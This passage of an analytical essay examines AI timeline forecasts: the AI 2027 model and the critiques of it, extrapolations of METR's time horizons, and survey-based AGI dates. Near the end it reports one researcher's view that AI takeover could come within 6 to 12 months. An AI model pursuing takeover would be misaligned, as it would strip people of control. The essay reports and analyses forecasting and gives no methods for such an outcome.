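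The test is a little unfair to the full forecast. The model gives about half its weight to other curves, so the forecast's median did move, to 2035. Lifland and Jurkovic reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the arguments for it apply mainly to long tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the inputs, but in making it they concede that the forecaster's judgment, rather than the measured horizon, has to limit the curve's growth.

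titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One was a version of the shrinking-doublings curve, with an initial doubling time of 4.6 months and a shrinkage of 8.4%. The other accelerated more gently and never became infinite. Each had three adjustable parameters and the fits were almost equally good, but the first gave an infinite horizon before 2030 and the second gave a few months. Six curves that one could defend in a similar way produced the following dates.

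| Assumption | Date for Jurkovic's requirement | Date for Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s shrinking curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
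| Growth levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. Events have since ruled out the two that reach Jurkovic's requirement in mid-2026, since METR's longest measured 80% horizon was then about three hours rather than the 240 he required. The next two rows differ by about two years and remain compatible with the measurements.

The critique also found that the "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially, because the code let AI speed up research under every option. Running the same equation backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had made progress on training methods only 3–30% faster.

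Critics also objected that the published forecast could mislead readers. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters chose by judgment. A widely shared chart labelled as *AI 2027*'s prediction did not come from the model and assumed that each doubling was 15% easier, not 10%.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. They accepted that the shared chart did not represent the model. They also dropped one argument for superexponential growth, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal had shown, shorter release delays would make the true trend slower than the public one.

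They did not accept that the critique overturned the main conclusion. Lifland's updated models still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the two considered their forecast, "unfortunately", the state of the art. Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's gentler alternative less plausible. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another reader of the code, describes setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. Lifland replied to such doubts that without superexponential growth, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the chance would still be above 10% if the rest of the model was right.

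*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model has to match past data, and argues that titotal's standard is too strict in places. No past data can show how fast a horizon grows from a month to ten years, so every forecast of that stretch requires some judgment, even a straight-line extrapolation. But titotal is right that a curve whose decisive parameter forecasters chose by intuition doesn't give readers independent evidence for a date, although it does make their reasoning easier to inspect.

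### Changes to the model and changes in the data

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025 after comments from Peter Johnson, another critic. The simple model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other model's from December 2028 to March 2030. No new measurements prompted these changes. About 13 of the 18 months added to the simple model came from allowing for diminishing returns to research.

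The update also let doubling times start shrinking later. They shrank from the start in 25% of simulations, and in most of the others they could start shrinking once the horizon was longer. titotal objected that no current measurement could support a curve that is exponential today and steepens later. Lifland's reason for allowing a later speedup was again that very long tasks should differ less from each other in difficulty.

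The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both versions. It ties the horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time, so slower growth in compute can lengthen the doubling times, while AI's help with research shortens them. The default trend is still superexponential, but users can choose another. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, an exponential trend delays the automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes the recent doubling time of about four months, coding is automated in 2030.

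Lifland's median settings put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027 in the old simple model and December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference of about five years as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including the compute needed for experiments | 1 year |
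| New parameter estimates | 1 year |

In the last row, only 0.6 years came from METR's 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. This new data accounts for about an eighth of the delay, and the group's changes to its model and assumptions account for the rest. Part of the first row came from a programming error. The code assumed that AI would speed up progress in training methods by a factor of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, when the correct factor was 1.87.

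Runaway growth after AI takes over all research is also less certain in the new model. The 2025 version assumed that each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new version's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only the AI's judgment about what to research improves, because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than that judgment improves. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations.

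News reports treated the new model as a retreat from 2027. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following The Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s rather than 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually and that the reports had compared the scenario's date with a later median. Lifland's median was 2030 when the scenario came out and about 2032 in December, after he added a year and a half to the model's result to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data.

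### The forecasts move earlier in 2026

Since December 2025 the group has mainly forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, as AI Productivity (2026) reports. Faster growth on METR's TH1.1 suite was one reason for these changes, so new measurements contributed more to them than to the long delay in the December forecast.

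In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts only slightly earlier, but the group felt more confident because its model and evidence had both improved. Its full title mentions revenue and uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate uplift than METR's horizon if someone measured uplift regularly.

The group has also compared the scenario with events, which reportedly moved at about 65% of the predicted pace at first and about 75% in a later check. The scenario's superhuman coder appears in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, and at 75% after 31 months, in November 2027. Both dates assume that the ratio stays the same, but the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027, so real progress would have to speed up too.

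In November 2026 the forecasters reportedly put their medians for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could do all AI research without people, between May and November 2027. Seven months earlier, Kokotajlo had not expected even the automated coder, which comes first in the group's model, until mid-2028. The revision followed METR's assessment of faster progress at Anthropic, which thezvi considers several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The assessment is new evidence that AI speeds up research at one company, but it does not show that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

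## The forecast that AI will outperform humans by 2030

The popular forecast for 2030 starts from METR's steady seven-month doubling time, so it does not depend on doubling times getting shorter. METR extended this trend to software tasks that take a person a month, and the forecast adds assumptions that METR did not make.

### From month-long software tasks to outperforming humans

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* extrapolates METR's data to estimate when the 50% horizon will pass 167 hours, or one working month. Its central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continues, the date would probably fall in 2027 or even late 2026. These ranges cover only noise in the data and choices of method. They exclude most of METR's uncertainty, which is about whether the trend will change and whether it holds for real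 work.

METR chose a month partly because of AI researcher Richard Ngo's definition of a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for the same task. Such an AI would therefore surpass people at founding startups or making scientific discoveries. A one-month horizon on METR's suite is much easier to reach, since the agent only has to complete half of the month-long software tasks. METR notes in a footnote that its forecast does not concern 1-month AGI.

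METR's other reason was that new employees often become useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn how a workplace operates, as they do. But METR's tasks come with nearly all the information needed to solve them, so a long horizon on them is weak evidence that an AI could do this. In the post announcing the study, Kwa and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet reliably handle the work of a remote executive assistant, and that it was unclear how the measured gains corresponded to real-world impact.

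IEEE Spectrum's July 2025 article repeated the 50% success rate and the restriction to software, but its examples of month-long tasks included starting a company and writing a novel. Its summary line said that by 2030 AI would greatly outperform humans at some complex intellectual tasks. Megan Kinniment of METR, whom the magazine interviewed, was more cautious. She expected such systems to speed up AI research but said hardware and robotics could still slow progress.

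| Version | Forecast for about 2030 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| METR | AI completes many month-long software tasks, half the time | the trend continues and holds for real software work |
| IEEE Spectrum's examples | AI can start a company or write a novel | the trend holds in other fields |
| IEEE Spectrum's summary | AI greatly outperforms humans at some complex intellectual tasks | AI does better than people, not just well enough to pass |
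| Popular version | AI outperforms humans at complex intellectual work | this holds for most such work |

People sharing the chart often left these steps out. According to Witkin, such posts usually warn that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Second Thoughts states the condition they omit, which is that the AI could do anything a person can do remotely in a month. Such an AI would be ready to automate much of the economy, the essay argues, because few jobs require plans longer than a month. The essay's example of a field that lagged behind software was the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could hardly solve although people often need only minutes. That example is now weaker, because GPT-6 Astra has scored 55% on the test without writing out its reasoning. A lagging field can catch up quickly, though one test does not show that every field will.

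Forecasts for 2030 were also circulating before METR published its chart. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. METR's extrapolation happened to give a similar date, so it seemed to confirm these forecasts, although it was about software tasks.

### The dates from newer measurements

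METR's 2026 measurements put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 3.8 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4. The table repeats this calculation for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which has the longest horizon on TH1.1, and for GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of one working week on the newer suite.

| Starting point | Task length | 7-month doublings | 4-month doublings | 3.6-month doublings |
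|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | one month | April 2028 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| | one year | May 2030 | July 2028 | April 2028 |
| 17.4 hours, April 2026 | one month | March 2028 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| | one year | April 2030 | July 2028 | April 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | one month | November 2027 | May 2027 | April 2027 |
| | one year | December 2029 | July 2028 | May 2028 |

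If a doubling time is right, the forecast date should stay the same when a newer model becomes the starting point. The dates stay the same with a four-month doubling time, but with a seven-month doubling time the date for a month of work moves five months earlier. This suggests that the horizon doubled about every four months during 2026. However, the 17.4-hour figure is above the limit of what METR can measure reliably, and the 40-hour figure comes from a different suite in which most of the human times are estimates.

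Errors in the human times would shift every date in the table. An error by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considers possible, would move the dates that assume a four-month doubling time by about five months in either direction. Taking people's failed attempts into account lengthens the horizons by 28–47%, which would bring the same dates forward by one or two months. The dates for a year of work are much less certain than these shifts suggest, because they extend the trend to tasks 50 times as long as the newest horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that, even within the old suite, multiplying task length by the same factor did not make tasks harder for AI by the same amount each time.

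*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) fitted lines to all the frontier models on TH1.1 with horizons of up to 16 hours, instead of starting from a single model. On the line since 2023, the horizon doubles every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. The paper estimated the uncertainty in the dates by resampling the models 10,000 times.

| Task length and success rate | Line since 2023 | Line since 2019 |
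|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| One month, 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| One month, 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| One year, 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

If the faster trend holds, the interval for when AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate runs from April 2027 to February 2028. This interval is too narrow because it reflects uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of tasks.

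Malo and colleagues also tested how well such a line predicts. They fitted one to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 and compared its predictions with eight later models. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6, which is about eight months of progress at one doubling every 129 days. They conclude that the earlier trend was too slow, but they do not conclude that progress will keep accelerating. The eight results are not independent, since METR tested all the models on the same tasks.

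GPT-6 Astra, which they did not include, supports the faster line. If its horizon is a working week, it reached that length in September 2026, three months earlier than the faster line predicts and 14 months earlier than the slower one does.

### Superhuman at some hard tasks

The forecast has already come true if it covers only "some" complex intellectual tasks, as IEEE Spectrum's summary put it. AI has achieved near-perfect scores on FrontierMath, and in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, although OpenAI says the others could contain errors. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real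 donations.

This reading does not depend on a trend, and it implies little about how well AI will do other work. Chess computers have beaten the world's best players since the late 1990s but can do nothing else. A persuasive conversation also takes only minutes, so an AI does not need a long time horizon to win one.

### Completing month-long software projects half the time

METR's own forecast, read narrowly, is about tasks like those in its suite. It will hold only if the trend continues at the recent pace for about another year and the estimated human times for the longest tasks are roughly right. If a month-long task is mostly a collection of shorter ones, as Cotra suggested, the time horizon might even reach a month sooner than forecast, without much gain in ability.

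For AI to complete real projects, its success on tests must also carry over to work. On requests from OpenAI's researchers, the 50% horizon was about 2.2 hours in October 2026. A working month is 76 times as long, which is 6.2 doublings. At one doubling every five months, the rate between March and October, agents would reach a horizon of one month in May 2029. At one doubling every three months, they would reach it in spring 2028, and at one every seven months, in June 2030. These dates are based on two rough data points from one company, and on tasks that its researchers chose to delegate. Still, they show that AI could complete month-long projects half the time by 2030, even starting from the much lower figures for real work.

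Malo and colleagues describe a project that shows both the progress and the remaining limits of AI agents. In early autumn 2026, the developers of the Craft suite began building free alternatives to 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. After 12 days the suite had 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of the recorded changes credited an AI tool. But in their roadmaps, the developers class nine of the programs as alpha versions and three as earlier than alpha, and rate them at a median of 50% ready for real work. More than 800 outsiders also submitted changes, so the suite is not an example of an agent completing a long project alone.

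Some businesses now have their own staff build software with coding agents instead of buying it, but the effect on the market is unclear. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase for this reason. Yet packaged software's share of American software investment rose between 2022 and 2025. Malo and colleagues stress that the dates they forecast for AI completing longer tasks are not predictions of when customers will stop buying software, because a product also has to be maintained, secured and connected to other systems.

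### Better than professionals at intellectual work

Most people understand the claim this way, and this reading needs the most additional premises. One is that other fields follow software closely enough. The rough estimate of the 50% horizon for computer use in mid-2026 was 17 minutes, which is 9.2 doublings short of a working month. Agents would reach a working month in mid-2029 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in late 2031 if it doubled every seven. Whether computer use meets the 2030 deadline therefore depends on its doubling time, which nobody has measured over several years.

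Jobs in which errors have serious consequences also require success rates much higher than 50%. If the 99% horizon is 6 to 10 doublings behind the 50% horizon and grows as fast, AI would reach 99% on month-long tasks between mid-2029 and late 2030 with a four-month doubling time. On METR's original trend, which reaches a month at 50% in mid-2029, it would do so between early 2033 and spring 2035. But a 99% requirement can be too strict, because people fail too, and METR's contractors failed most of the 12-hour tasks. AI could outperform people well before it reached 99%, though an employee who knows the work would be harder to beat than METR's contractors, who were new to each task.

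The forecast's premise about judgment has the least evidence. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and there is no trend from which to calculate when that will change. By 2030, AI could automate most of the tasks in a profession that combines checkable work with judgment, while the profession still depends on people for the rest. That would be a large economic change, but it would not mean that AI outperforms the professionals.

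### What other forecasters predict

Forecasts that do not start from METR's chart range from 2027 to 2050 and later, partly because they define the milestone differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), uses one of the strictest definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, requires AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, uses lists of specific tests.

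| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | one system passes a Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | one system passes a longer Turing test and tests of knowledge and coding, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
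| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that is 80%. Half of that probability falls before 2050, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and the date with even odds is later. The word "every" also makes the date later, because AI that had overtaken the best people in all office occupations except one would not qualify.

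Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task, but 2116 for machines being able to fully automate every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two events are nearly the same, and the 69-year gap shows that the dates are less reliable than their precision suggests. The Metaculus forecast of October 2032 is less useful to anyone interested in intellectual work, because the model car requirement makes it depend on robotics.

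AI companies name earlier dates, usually for narrower goals. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher fall in 2027. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that AI was "a small number of years" from surpassing most humans at most things, according to The News International's *AI to overtake human brainpower*. AI could meet that standard and still be worse than lawyers at law and engineers at designing bridges, because most humans can do neither.

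Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to thezvi, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential for AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. The argument for these dates is that AI is speeding up its own development. A constant doubling time does not support them, so the strongest current versions of the claim largely no longer rely on the chart that made it popular.

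In September 2026 Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He objects to the technology rather than the pace, so a longer horizon on software tasks would not refute him. If he is right, progress in some kinds of intellectual work should stall however much companies spend. Existing measurements show no such stall, but they cover few of the fields where one would expect it.

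### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress in their short-term forecasts. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel substantially underestimates progress.

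Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, even though they included a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Company leaders slightly overestimated the pace, and what they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

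That is a reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but it does not show by how much. Even forecasters who were badly wrong about mathematics scores could be right that high scores take a long time to turn into better work in every profession. Todd's correction for company leaders can at least be applied to their best-known prediction. If "within five years" in early 2025 means five to 15 years, AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040. However, the correction is based on predictions about the next few months, and nobody has yet been able to check a five-year prediction about AGI.
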